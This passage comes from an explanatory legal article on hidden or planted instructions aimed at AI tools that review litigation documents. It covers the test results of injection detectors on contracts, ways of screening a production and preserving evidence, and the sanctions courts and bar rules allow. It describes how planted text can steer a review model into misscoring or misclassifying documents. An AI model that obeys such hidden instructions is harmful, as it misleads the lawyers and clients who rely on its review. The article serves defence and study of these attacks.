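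Litigation software often works more like the second setting. Relativity uses OCR on files "where text extraction isn't possible", such as pictures of text. An ordinary Word file already has stored text, so its hidden words can go into the extracted text without OCR. Bush and Gray's warning is correct for such a system, even though they identify the wrong step as the cause.

A legal team can usefully ask a vendor whether its product makes an image of every page and gives the model only the text that OCR reads from that image. CoCounsel does this for Word and PDF files, if Thomson Reuters' description is accurate. But OCR can introduce errors into a file whose stored text had none.

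### Hidden text that belongs in the file

The same OCR programs are a major source of innocent hidden text. When OCRmyPDF makes a scanned page searchable, it places the recognised words over the image as an invisible layer. A production of scanned paper may have such a layer on every page, so hidden text suggests planting only when it includes words that don't appear on the visible page.

Even that comparison has to allow for mistakes. Researchers sampled 120 contracts from each of two collections and found words broken up by stray spaces in 90% of one sample and all of the other. Software that required an exact match would flag almost everything, so the software has to ignore damaged words and look for whole phrases or sentences that have no counterpart on the page. Schlegel, the Louisiana judge, asked whether such a mismatch is a glitch, an OCR artifact or a sign of hidden content, and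 often the only way to tell is to look at the file.

Review platforms already record much of this. DISCO, an e-discovery software company, says its product detects comments, tracked revisions, speaker notes, and hidden rows and sheets. The product also has a separate searchable category for text whose color matches the background. That category is a sensible place to begin, since such text has fewer innocent uses than a comment or a speaker note. ZyLAB puts an icon beside documents with content that its viewer doesn't show, and Relativity has a field that records whether an Office file contains hidden data.

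A file with a blank hidden-data field may still contain hidden data. One of Relativity's older extraction options, for example, leaves that field blank for Word and PowerPoint files. ZyLAB's product distinguishes files it has analysed from those on which the analysis failed or never ran. A team that searches only for positive results would miss the unanalysed files.

### Detectors that look for instructions

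An injection detector searches text for instructions aimed at a model, so it can catch visible planted text. Galileu's alert in the Brazilian labour case shows that screening a file before a model processes it can work. Most published detectors are small classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples and return a score, and they need little enough computing power to run on every document.

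Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) published the first false positive rates for such detectors on legal contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. All three work for Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a vendor can defend such a product. They released their test material and ran the detectors on a public collection of contracts, so others can check much of the work.

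Researchers tested 11 freely available detectors on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. They first ran the detectors on the unaltered contracts to count false alarms. Then they took 60 contracts from each collection, planted nine different instructions in each contract, one at a time, and compared each altered copy's score with the original's.

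The table shows results for six of the detectors and for two language models from Anthropic. A separation score of 1 means the altered copy always scored higher than the original, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | False positives, private contracts | False positives, public contracts | Separation, private | Separation, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
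| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Heimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 11 detectors was usable for this purpose. Some flagged most of the clean contracts. Others flagged almost nothing but couldn't tell an altered contract from the original, so the fact that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0% doesn't show that it works. Horizon Labs' detector was the best at telling the two apart, but it flagged more than a tenth of the clean contracts and also reacted to harmless additions. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, no detector found more than 38% of the planted instructions in the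 private contracts. A plain search for five stock patterns flagged 0.29% of the private contracts, and no detector had both fewer false alarms and more detections than that search.

Contracts normally contain instructions to the parties, which makes planted instructions hard to pick out. For several detectors, the score depended almost entirely on the contract. With ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for about 98% of the variation in scores on the private collection, and the planted instruction accounted for almost none.

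Longer documents are more prone to false alarms because the detectors read a contract in passages and flag the whole document if any passage looks suspicious. The median contract had 13 passages. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole contract would be about 9% ($1 - 0.993^{13} \approx 0.087$). Length also makes planted text harder to find. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors did poorly on résumés, which they attribute to the large amount of ordinary text around the planted words.

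The language models did far better. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 written directions for recognising planted instructions, and Opus separated every altered contract from its original. Haiku, the cheaper model, came close, but it also flagged a harmless request to AI readers more than 80% of the time. The researchers then had Haiku read every passage and Opus check only those Haiku flagged. This combination found 90.0% of the planted instructions, flagged none of the clean contracts in the test, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus alone.

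The order of the two models matters here because a document counts as flagged only if both models flag it. Accepting a flag from any one detector has the opposite effect. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI systems that use the web, combining detectors this way caught more of some types of attack than the best single detector did. But the combined false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors tended to flag different innocent passages.

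The results are limited even for contracts. The study planted only instructions in readable text, so it didn't test hidden formatting or false statements that contain no instruction. Its main test used a single review question, about service commitments. When the researchers switched to a question about confidentiality, three detectors' separation scores changed by 0.13 to 0.40. A language model that screens documents also has to read the planted text, so an opponent who expected such a screen might try to mislead it too.

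### Ten planted documents among 100,000

Suppose a receiving party screens a production of 100,000 documents, ten of which contain planted text, and the published rates apply. The number of clean documents flagged is the false positive rate times 99,990. The number of documents with planted text found is ten times the screen's recall for planted text.

| Screen | Measured false positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Planted documents found |
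|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 8.64% | About 8,640 | About 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, confident flags only | 0.53% | About 530 | About 8 |
| Haiku, with Opus checking its flags | 0.00% | 0 to about 4,900 | About 9 |
| PhantomLint | 0.092% | About 90 | Up to 10, if all are hidden instructions |

With PIGuard, a legal team would open about 1,600 clean files for every planted one. Checking the flagged files at a minute each would take 144 hours, and about half of the planted documents would still be undetected. That last estimate comes from the confidentiality test, where PIGuard found 53.6% of the planted instructions at its normal setting.

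The second screen uses only Haiku and counts a flag only when the model reports at least 95% confidence. Its recall was 84.4%, so it would find about eight of the ten. Checking its 530 false alarms would take about nine hours, which is reasonable in a large case. But the 0.53% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it doesn't match any whole number of contracts out of either 60 or 683, and it isn't clear what the researchers counted.

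The two-model method's 0.00% needs even more care because it comes from only 60 clean contracts. If the true false positive rate were $r$, the chance of no false alarms in 60 contracts would be $(1-r)^{60}$, which is still 5% when $r$ is about 4.9%. A true rate of nearly 5% would therefore be compatible with the result, and in this production it would mean about 4,900 false alarms. The rates for the two Claude models in the earlier table seem to have the same weakness, since 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to one and three contracts out of 60. The method may well be as good as it appears, but lowering the upper bound from 4.9% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean documents without a false alarm.

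False alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously because nearly all of them are false. Murray warns of this, as do Heimann and colleagues. Someone who has dismissed 500 harmless flags may dismiss the next one without reading it properly. If the opponent planted nothing, which is probably the usual case, every flag will be false.

A detector's false-alarm rate on contracts is also a poor predictor of its rate on email, which makes up much of a typical production. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on several kinds of text, including short passages from business emails. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of the email passages, but 43% and 61% of the contracts in the two Ivo collections. Length explains part of the difference. A median contract is about as long as 32 of those passages, and if each passage had an independent 1.2% chance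 of being flagged, at least one of the 32 would be flagged about 32% of the time. The rest of the difference is probably due to the language of contracts.

Some detectors may do no better on email than on contracts. PIGuard flagged 9.4% of Liu's ordinary passages, which were a mixture of emails, web pages and software documentation. That is a higher rate than for whole contracts in the private collection. If it flagged the same share of ordinary emails in a production, it would raise more than the 8,640 false alarms in the example.

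Detection rates carried over even less well from one kind of text to another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of planted instructions in one standard test and 2.1% in another, both with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives. Its developers had trained it on material from the first test. Liu used only fixed attacks from public collections and regards the detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who targeted a specific detector would probably evade it more often.

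A legal team can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on a few thousand of its own client's emails, contracts and reports before using it on the opponent's. The test needs no planted text, because almost every flag in the client's own files should be a false alarm. Recall is harder to measure, and a published figure from a different kind of document is a weak substitute.

### Checking answers against the documents

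A lawyer can also look for the effects of planted text by comparing the model's answer with the passage it cites. Relativity's automatic quotation check does part of this. If the check fails and a retry doesn't help, Relativity recommends that a person review the document. Spreadsheets and PDF forms are more likely to fail the check for reasons unrelated to planted text.

A quotation from hidden text would pass the automatic check, because the hidden text was part of what the model received, so somebody has to look for the quotation on the page. But according to Relativity's *aiR for Review Analysis*, citation highlighting works best in the extracted-text-only view, and users should try that view if a highlight doesn't appear in the original format. A lawyer who follows this advice may see a hidden sentence highlighted among ordinary ones, with no sign that it is missing from the page. When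 a highlight appears only in the extracted text, the cause is usually a formatting problem, but it is worth a quick check against the original.

Heimann and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for false statements, which detectors aren't meant to find. That check shows whether the document supports the model's answer, but not whether the document is true.

Documents with low scores usually have no quotations to check. Reviewers could instead score the same documents twice, first from their extracted text and then from OCR of the page images. Relativity reports that scores can vary between runs, usually by one level, and that a change from 4 to 1 is rare. A document that scored 1 on its extracted text and 4 on its OCR text would therefore deserve attention, even if no detector had flagged it.

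This would roughly double the cost of the review and wouldn't reveal planted text that is in plain view. It also takes some preparation, because Relativity's software doesn't normally extract a file's text again when someone reloads the file with different settings. Nobody has published a test of the idea, but it targets the error that matters most to the receiving party, which is an important document getting a low score.

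People still need to read the originals of the most consequential documents. Bush and Gray, who think a lawyer's duty of competence may require screening, advise human review of source materials before anyone relies on AI for a decision that affects rights or obligations. In a lawsuit, those materials would include any document a lawyer intends to quote in a motion, show to a witness or rely on in settlement advice.

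That rule protects the documents a lawyer has already chosen, but not the ones the tool has hidden. To find those, the team has to select some documents to read without using the model's scores. It can select them by sender, recipient and date, as long as that information is reliable. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 documents involve the main witnesses in the most important weeks, and six of the ten planted documents are among them. By reading all 2,000, the team would read those six, while a random sample of 2,000 would contain, on average, 0.2 of the ten.

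### Keeping the flagged originals

When a team finds suspicious text, it is sensible to remove it from a copy and rerun the review on that copy, but replacing the original with the cleaned copy would destroy the best evidence of what happened. Forced OCR, for example, discards hidden text and turns form fields into part of a picture. If only that version remained, nobody could show what the hidden words were, where they were in the file or how somebody had concealed them.

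Flagged text may also be genuine and valuable. Austin, writing on eDiscovery Daily Blog, describes a search that found a word that appeared in a spreadsheet's text but not in the document's image. The word was in a hidden comment, which led the legal team to a person its client could question under oath. Automatically filtering out all hidden text would have removed that lead.

The team also needs the original to work out whether the planted text had any effect. They can run the same model and review criteria several times each on the original and on a copy without the suspicious passage, since scores vary a little between runs. A consistent difference would be good evidence that the passage changed the result. The team would then know which earlier decisions to redo, along with any summaries or witness outlines that relied on the document.

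This comparison works only if the team has kept records of the review as well as the file. Bush and Gray recommend that organisations plan to preserve prompts and logs when they suspect an injection. For a review tool, that would mean keeping the review criteria, the extracted text, the model's answer, the date, and the version of the model and software. The version is easy to overlook and may be impossible to recover later, because vendors replace their models.

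The safest routine is to leave the produced file untouched, record its hash, and do all testing and cleaning on copies. A hash is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. The team should also keep the original disc or download, along with any cover letter, to show that nobody on the receiving side added the text.

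## What the rules say about a party that plants text

A receiving party that has found planted text and kept the original file can take the matter to a judge. A rule that forbids planting text will probably be easy to find, but proving who added the words, and why, may be much harder. The one known US ruling on planted text, Judge Spader's decision in *Elliott*, concerned court filings. Some of the rules that commentators have cited since then apply only partly to discovery, or not at all.

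### How Judge Spader justified the sanction

Spader relied partly on a certification that every filer makes. In June 2026 Connecticut's court rules, the Practice Book, gained section 4-9, on generative AI. According to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, anyone who files a paper now represents that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to meet their legal and professional obligations on the use of AI. Under a revised section 4-2(b), the filer's signature also certifies compliance with the AI rule. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Spader found Elliott's hidden text "irreconcilable with the good-faith certification required of every filer".

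He also relied on the court's inherent authority, which doesn't depend on a specific rule. He needed it because section 4-9 mainly requires filers to check what an AI tool produces. In a passage that Berman quotes, he accepted that this duty left Elliott's conduct "untouched". Finding a breach of a certification tied to that section therefore seems somewhat inconsistent, but most likely the general promise of good faith is wider than the specific duty to check citations. In any case, inherent authority alone could have supported the sanction.

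Spader compared planted text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge. Koebler quotes him also asking readers to consider how improper it would be for a party to have an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. Judges and jurors decide cases, so both comparisons fit best when the planted text is aimed at the court.

The court treated the attempt itself as the wrong, which removed what might have been Elliott's best defence, that nothing happened. In *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, Zeller quotes the judge's analogy to a concealed falsehood, which is improper even if the intended victim never reads it. Elliott's text might not have worked on a real model either. When Koebler gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, it produced a ruling against Elliott. Asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed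 the text and ignored it. If courts required proof that a model was misled, a judge would have to run experiments on software that may since have changed.

According to Bush and Gray, Spader distinguished the case from *Tov Realty v. Suarez*, a 2026 Connecticut Supreme Court case about a lawyer who filed citations invented by an AI tool, because Elliott had acted deliberately, not negligently. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, draw the same contrast with *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited fictitious decisions from ChatGPT. But that contrast is less clear than they suggest. The judge in *Mata* found bad faith, partly because the lawyers stood by the invented cases after the other side had questioned them.

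Elliott's conduct after the warning mattered in a similar way. Kumar and Kumar quote Spader as saying that a first offence might have earned a "no harm, no foul" sanction, but that repeating it after a warning called for a firmer response. A discovery dispute may involve no repeat offence after a warning, because a party can hand over its documents once, months before anyone finds the planted text, and then deny knowing about it.

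### What carries over to a production

Spader described a filing as a communication to both the court and the opposing party. He presumed that the hidden instructions might be meant for the court, its staff or opposing counsel, so his reasoning covers a litigant who targets the other side's software. But the comparison with a secret approach to the judge fits discovery productions poorly, as does the Practice Book certification, which applies to papers filed with the court.

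His broader point, that a party may not use the court's process to deceive someone who has to rely on it, fits discovery well because the receiving party usually has no other source for the documents. But no known court has applied the point to planted text in a production.

In one respect, discovery may be an easier case than *Elliott*. A filing is the litigant's own argument, so Elliott was free to address AI readers openly in it, but a produced document is evidence. A party that adds words to an old memo and then presents it as the original has falsified the memo, whether or not a person can see the words. The receiving party would only have to show that the file differs from the one the company kept, not that instructions to machines are improper, which is a newer question. Hiding the words would still be evidence of why somebody added them.

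### Rules 11 and 26(g)

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the usual basis for sanctions over papers filed in federal court. A lawyer or unrepresented party who presents a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose and that its factual claims have support or are likely to get it. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, published before *Elliott*, correctly mentions Rule 11 as a risk for US lawyers who copy the conduct in *Barros*, the Brazilian labour case. The rule is relevant because *Barros* concerned a petition, which is a paper filed with a court.

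Bush and Gray, who are partners at the same firm, also list Rule 11 among the sanctions for hiding instructions in "a filing, discovery response or correspondence". They are wrong about discovery responses, because Rule 11(d) excludes disclosures and discovery requests, responses, objections and motions under Rules 26 to 37. Rule 11 would apply only if a party later filed the document in court, for example as an exhibit to a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial).

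Discovery has its own certification in Rule 26(g). When a party answers a request for documents, its lawyer, or the party itself if it has no lawyer, signs a written response setting out what the party will produce and what it objects to. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the signer, the party or both, even if nobody proves bad faith.

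Whether this covers the contents of the documents depends on where the planted text is and what the signer knew:

- If the text is in the signed response itself, or in written answers to the other side's questions, Rule 26(g) plainly applies, because the signer vouches for that paper.
- If the text is in the produced files and the signer knew about it, the rule probably applies. The signer could argue that the certification covers only the response and not the files. But a response that promises the requested documents, signed by someone who knows that the files are doctored, is hard to describe as having no improper purpose.
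- If the text is in the produced files and the signer didn't know, there is no violation as long as the inquiry was reasonable.

According to a 1983 note by the committee that drafts the federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable effort to make sure that the client has provided all the responsive information and documents available to it, not that the client's factual answers are true. The rule doesn't require a lawyer who produces 200,000 files to vouch for every sentence in them, which no lawyer could do. A lawyer would be in a much weaker position if the lawyer's vendor had reported hidden instructions in the client's internal memos and the lawyer signed without asking about them.

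Rule 26(g) may not cover a client who secretly plants text and deceives its own lawyer. Sanctions under the rule depend on an improper certification, and the deceived lawyer's certification may be proper.

### Rule 37 and inherent power

Rule 37 mostly punishes parties for disobeying a court's discovery orders. Under Rule 37(b), a judge can treat disputed facts as established, exclude evidence, dismiss a claim or enter a default judgment. The receiving party would need to point to an order that the planted text violated, and a general order to produce documents might not be specific enough. An ESI protocol would help if it required unaltered files and the judge had entered it as an order. The receiving party doesn't have to prove bad faith to get the lighter sanctions, but since 1958 the US Supreme Court has required wilfulness, bad faith or some fault for dismissal.

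Even without an earlier order, Rule 37(a) treats an evasive or incomplete response as a failure to respond. A receiving party could argue that an altered memo isn't the memo it requested, and ask the judge to compel production of the original. If it won, it would get a clean copy and the other side would usually have to pay the cost of the motion, which is a mild outcome for deliberate deception.

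Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic information, is a poor fit for planted text. It applies when data is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. Adding text to a file may not destroy any information, particularly if an earlier copy survives. If someone overwrote the only original, the judge could order measures to cure the resulting prejudice. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

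Federal judges can address most of these gaps through their inherent power to sanction clients as well as lawyers. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court held that they can order a party that acts in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, even when specific rules also cover some of the conduct. A client that tricked its own lawyer into producing doctored files would be an obvious candidate for such an order.

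In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), a case about a tyre company that had withheld test results in discovery, the Supreme Court held that a compensatory fee award under this power can include only fees that the misconduct caused. A receiving party could therefore claim the cost of redoing its review if planted text had misled the review tool, but if a detector had caught the text at once, the claim would be for the cost of investigating, which might be small. So even if other courts agree with Spader that the attempt is itself the misconduct, the amount of compensation would depend largely on the attempt's effects.

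Many federal courts also require clear and convincing evidence before they punish someone under this power, a higher standard than the usual civil "more likely than not". In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge found that the record "clearly and convincingly" showed that a former government lawyer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. The lawyer had used an AI tool and not checked its output, and the judge publicly reprimanded him. That standard is harder to meet when nobody knows who wrote the planted text.

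### The professional conduct rules

Lawyers can also face discipline from the state that licenses them. Most US states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Commentators cite several of these rules, and each would require different proof.

| Model Rule | Conduct it covers | What someone would have to prove | Fit with a production |
|---|---|---|---|
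| 3.3, candour to the tribunal | Knowingly making false statements to a court or offering false evidence | The lawyer actually knew of the falsehood | Limited until someone uses the document in testimony or before a judge |
| 3.4, fairness to the opponent | Unlawfully altering or concealing potential evidence, falsifying evidence, or helping someone else do so | The lawyer did it or helped, and, for alteration, some other law forbade it | Good |
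| 4.1, truthfulness to others | Knowingly making a false statement of material fact | A factual statement that was false, important and known to be false | Good for false statements, poor for instructions |
| 8.4(c), dishonesty | Fraud, deceit or misrepresentation | Dishonest conduct, usually knowing or intentional | Good |
| 8.4(d), harm to the justice system | Conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice | Harm or likely harm to the process, with the test varying by state | Fairly good |

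Rule 3.4 is the closest match because it deals with evidence and the opposing party and does not depend on a judge reading anything. It bans only "unlawful" alteration of documents, so a disciplinary authority would have to show that the alteration violated some other law. In a federal case, it could cite the obstruction statute, which makes it a crime to corruptly alter a record, or try to, in order to impair its integrity for use in an official proceeding. It might also be able to cite a court order or the duty to preserve evidence.

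An instruction to a machine is hard to treat as a "statement of material fact" under Rule 4.1 because it doesn't assert anything. But a lawyer who knew about the planted text would break the rule by describing the files as true copies in a cover letter.

Rule 8.4(a) directly parallels Spader's view of attempts, making it misconduct to try to violate any of the other rules. A lawyer could therefore face discipline for planting text even if no model ever read it.

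Rule 3.3 may matter most to a lawyer who did nothing wrong at first. Under Rule 3.3(b), a lawyer who knows that anyone has engaged in criminal or fraudulent conduct related to the case must take reasonable steps to remedy it, including telling the court if necessary. The official commentary lists unlawfully destroying or concealing evidence as an example of such conduct. A lawyer who learned after a production that the client had doctored the files to mislead the opponent's review probably couldn't keep quiet about it.

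### Proving who meant it

Under these rules, "knowing" means actual knowledge, though a court or disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances. Spader could infer Elliott's purpose from the fact that the text was hidden, because Elliott had written the filing, put his name on it and admitted adding the text. In a production, hidden text would show only what its author intended, and that author may have no connection with the lawsuit.

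Suppose an employer faces a claim of discrimination in hiring and has to produce 10,000 job applications. At the rates in the résumé study, about 100 of them would contain hidden text, and perhaps as many as ten would contain hidden instructions to an AI model. The applicants would have written all of it to get past hiring software. The employer has to produce the files as they are, because removing the hidden text would alter evidence. If the receiving party found ten hidden instructions in this production, they would not be evidence of misconduct by the employer.

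The same is true of emails from suppliers, marketing material and anything else that outsiders sent to the company. A producing party that notices such text would be wise to mention it in a cover letter, which takes little effort and makes a later accusation much harder to sustain. It isn't clear that the rules require this, since the commentary to Rule 4.1 says that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent.

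The date the text was written is often the best evidence of its purpose. If hidden text was already in a file in 2023 and the dispute arose in 2025, the author most likely meant it for a reader outside the lawsuit. Companies have to preserve relevant documents once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the text appears in the produced copy of a memo but not in a backup from before the dispute, somebody changed a document that the company had a duty to preserve, and the change is hard to explain innocently. Text that refers to the lawsuit is also very unlikely to have been written before the dispute.

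Proof that someone inside the company made the change does not identify the person, who might have been one employee hiding a personal mistake. Because the company controlled the files, the judge could order clean copies and might make the company pay for the extra work. A finding that the company itself acted in bad faith would need more evidence, such as emails about the change or a pattern in which only the most damaging documents had been altered. The receiving party may need a court order to get drafts, backups and logs. If lawyers were involved, the company may claim privilege over their messages, but that claim could fail under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud.

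Bush and Gray point out that the professional rules don't apply to non-lawyers, although their conduct may support other claims, such as fraud, unfair competition or unauthorised access to a computer. In the lawsuit, clients and self-represented parties can still face sanctions under Rule 37 and the court's inherent power, and a self-represented party who signs a discovery response makes the Rule 26(g) certification personally.

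Courts read self-represented litigants' papers generously, but Spader wrote that this generosity makes allowance for their lack of legal training and "stops at the misuse of the process itself". Ropes & Gray report that another judge, Oliver, found "subjective bad faith" and a violation of Rule 11 because a man had friends produce his motions with AI and misrepresented to the court where they came from. Inexperience may excuse a badly organised production, but it doesn't explain hidden instructions to the opponent's software.

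### Whether courts need a new rule

The AI rules that US courts adopted in 2026 mainly cover what AI produces. New York's rule took effect on 1 June. It lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but holds them responsible for false citations and other fabricated material, according to LexBlog (2026). Connecticut's trial-court rule followed later that month. Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors* reports that the state's appellate courts then published their own rules, with further grounds for sanctions.

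*Elliott* is the best evidence that courts can manage without a rule on planted text. Spader had no US precedent and a new AI rule that didn't fit, but he still reached a decision 13 days after Elliott filed the motion. Broad duties also adapt better than detailed ones. A rule against white text, for instance, would be out of date as soon as someone hid text another way, and a litigant might argue that whatever the rule left out was allowed. The US Patent and Trademark Office has taken a similar approach. Bush and Gray note that in 2024 it confirmed that its existing duties of candour still apply when people use AI.

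One argument for a written ban is that penalties are unpredictable without one, as the contrast between Elliott's filing restriction and the fine in *Barros* suggests. Connecticut's rule warns that failing to check AI output can lead to a nonsuit (a ruling that ends the plaintiff's case) or a default judgment, but it names no penalty for deliberately corrupting someone else's tool, which is the more serious wrong. A ban would also give fair warning to people without lawyers, such as Elliott, who saw little abuse in what he had done.

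Existing duties seem to be enough for court filings. The case for a new duty is stronger in discovery, because Rule 11 doesn't apply, Rule 26(g) may miss a client who deceives its lawyer, Rule 37(b) requires a prior court order, and sanctions under a court's inherent power usually require proof of bad faith. Amending the federal rules typically takes about three years, but parties can address much of the problem sooner in their ESI protocol. Each side could promise that nobody acting for it has added text to the files since the duty to preserve them arose, and that it will disclose any hidden instructions it knows of in documents written by outsiders.

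If the judge entered that protocol as an order, breaking a promise in it would fall under Rule 37(b), and the receiving party could seek the lighter sanctions without proving anyone's state of mind. That party would still have to show that someone on the producing side added the text later, which could require the file's history or an earlier copy. A producing party would probably agree to report hidden text it happens to find, but it might object to having to search every file for text that other people hid.

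## What the rules ask of the lawyer whose tool reads the documents

If a producing party won't search its files for text that outsiders hid, the job falls to the lawyers who receive the files. The Model Rules set general duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision, but they don't mention screening documents before an AI model reads them. Whether a lawyer who skips the screening has broken a rule therefore depends mostly on what counts as reasonable.

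### Competence, confidentiality and supervision

Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to bring the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary" for the work. The official commentary adds that they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers don't have to become AI experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In an example close to document review, the committee says that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of documents and found them accurate.

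That is sensible advice for ordinary errors, because the tool will probably make similar mistakes in the contracts nobody read. It works less well for planted text, because a test on clean documents reveals little about how the tool handles altered ones. A lawyer could follow the example and still miss the errors that planted text causes.

State guidance has mostly followed the same approach. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for the work. Internet For Lawyers (2026), in a list of state opinions updated in July, gives their common themes as competence, confidentiality and checking AI output for accuracy. California may amend the rules themselves to address AI. *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*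 (Butler, 2026) reports that a State Bar committee approved proposed amendments to six rules in March, including those on competence, confidentiality and supervision.

Some lawyers think the guidance is inadequate. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls recent advice from both bodies "incomplete, imprecise, or incorrect". The law-journal article *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025) argues that verification requires human legal reasoning as well as a search for invented material.

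Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. Under its commentary, deciding whether efforts are reasonable means weighing the sensitivity of the information and the likelihood of disclosure against the cost and difficulty of extra safeguards. Planted text threatens confidentiality most when a tool can take actions, such as sending messages or opening other clients' files.

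Sheehan and Solwa (2026) warn in *Prompt injection* that planted text could also lead a tool to misclassify privileged documents. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a party that discloses a privileged document by accident keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and to correct it. An opponent could argue that unscreened AI review wasn't a reasonable step. Parties can avoid most of that argument by asking the judge for a Rule 502(d) order, which can preserve the privilege no matter how careful they were.

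Lawyers can also breach confidentiality while investigating planted text, for example by pasting a suspicious file into a public chatbot to see what happens. ComplexDiscovery's *Prompt privacy* (2026) reports that in March a federal court in Kansas barred the parties in one case from putting any discovery material into public AI tools, because they would have no practical way to get it back.

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers, non-lawyer staff and outside vendors work consistently with these duties. Opinion 512 calls for clear policies and training on AI. Bush and Gray would add training on prompt injection and an inventory of the AI tools people use, including unapproved ones. In a large review, a vendor's technician or a temporary reviewer may be the first to notice odd extracted text, so they need to know whom to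 tell.

### Lawyers who missed an opponent's false citations

The nearest comparison is with cases in which lawyers failed to notice citations that an opponent's AI tool had apparently made up. The best-known is *Dec v. Mullin* (reproduced on FindLaw), a March 2026 decision by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. Danuta Dec was challenging an immigration decision, and her lawyer's brief cited two cases and a quotation that don't exist. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had probably copied the passage from another brief. The judges found her denial plausible and admonished her but imposed no further sanction.

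The court also criticised the government's lawyers, writing that their failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", but it didn't sanction them. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, note that the remark is arguably dicta, meaning it wasn't necessary to the decision and doesn't bind later courts. They doubt that Rule 11 or Rule 26(g) would support sanctions against a lawyer who missed an opponent's false citations, unless that lawyer repeated them in a signed response.

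The oversight can still hurt a lawyer in other ways. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations. The court also found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side hadn't reported the fabrications. In a Minnesota case, a judge called a similar failure "troubling" and said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases an opponent cites. Ward adds a 2026 New York appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which the court noted that neither opposing lawyer had alerted it.

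Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own submissions are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses whether competence and diligence require a lawyer to find misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court.

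Planted text in a production is harder for a lawyer to catch than a nonexistent case in a brief. A brief may cite a few dozen cases, and the Seventh Circuit noted that lawyers can run an entire brief through Westlaw or LexisNexis to check them. The search will usually show if a case doesn't exist. A production may contain 100,000 files, and there is no equivalent database of planted text to check them against.

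The harm is different too. A false citation can mislead the judge, so judges have their own reason to want opposing lawyers to point it out. When a lawyer misses planted text in a production, it mainly harms that lawyer's client, and any complaint would more likely be a malpractice claim or a report to the bar.

The comparison becomes much closer if the lawyer repeats the tool's mistake in court. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which one side's lawyer drafted an order that relied on fake cases the other side had cited, and the trial court adopted it. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that the drafting lawyer's client had given up the right to complain. A court could be similarly unsympathetic to a lawyer who files a motion based on a false AI summary without opening the document.

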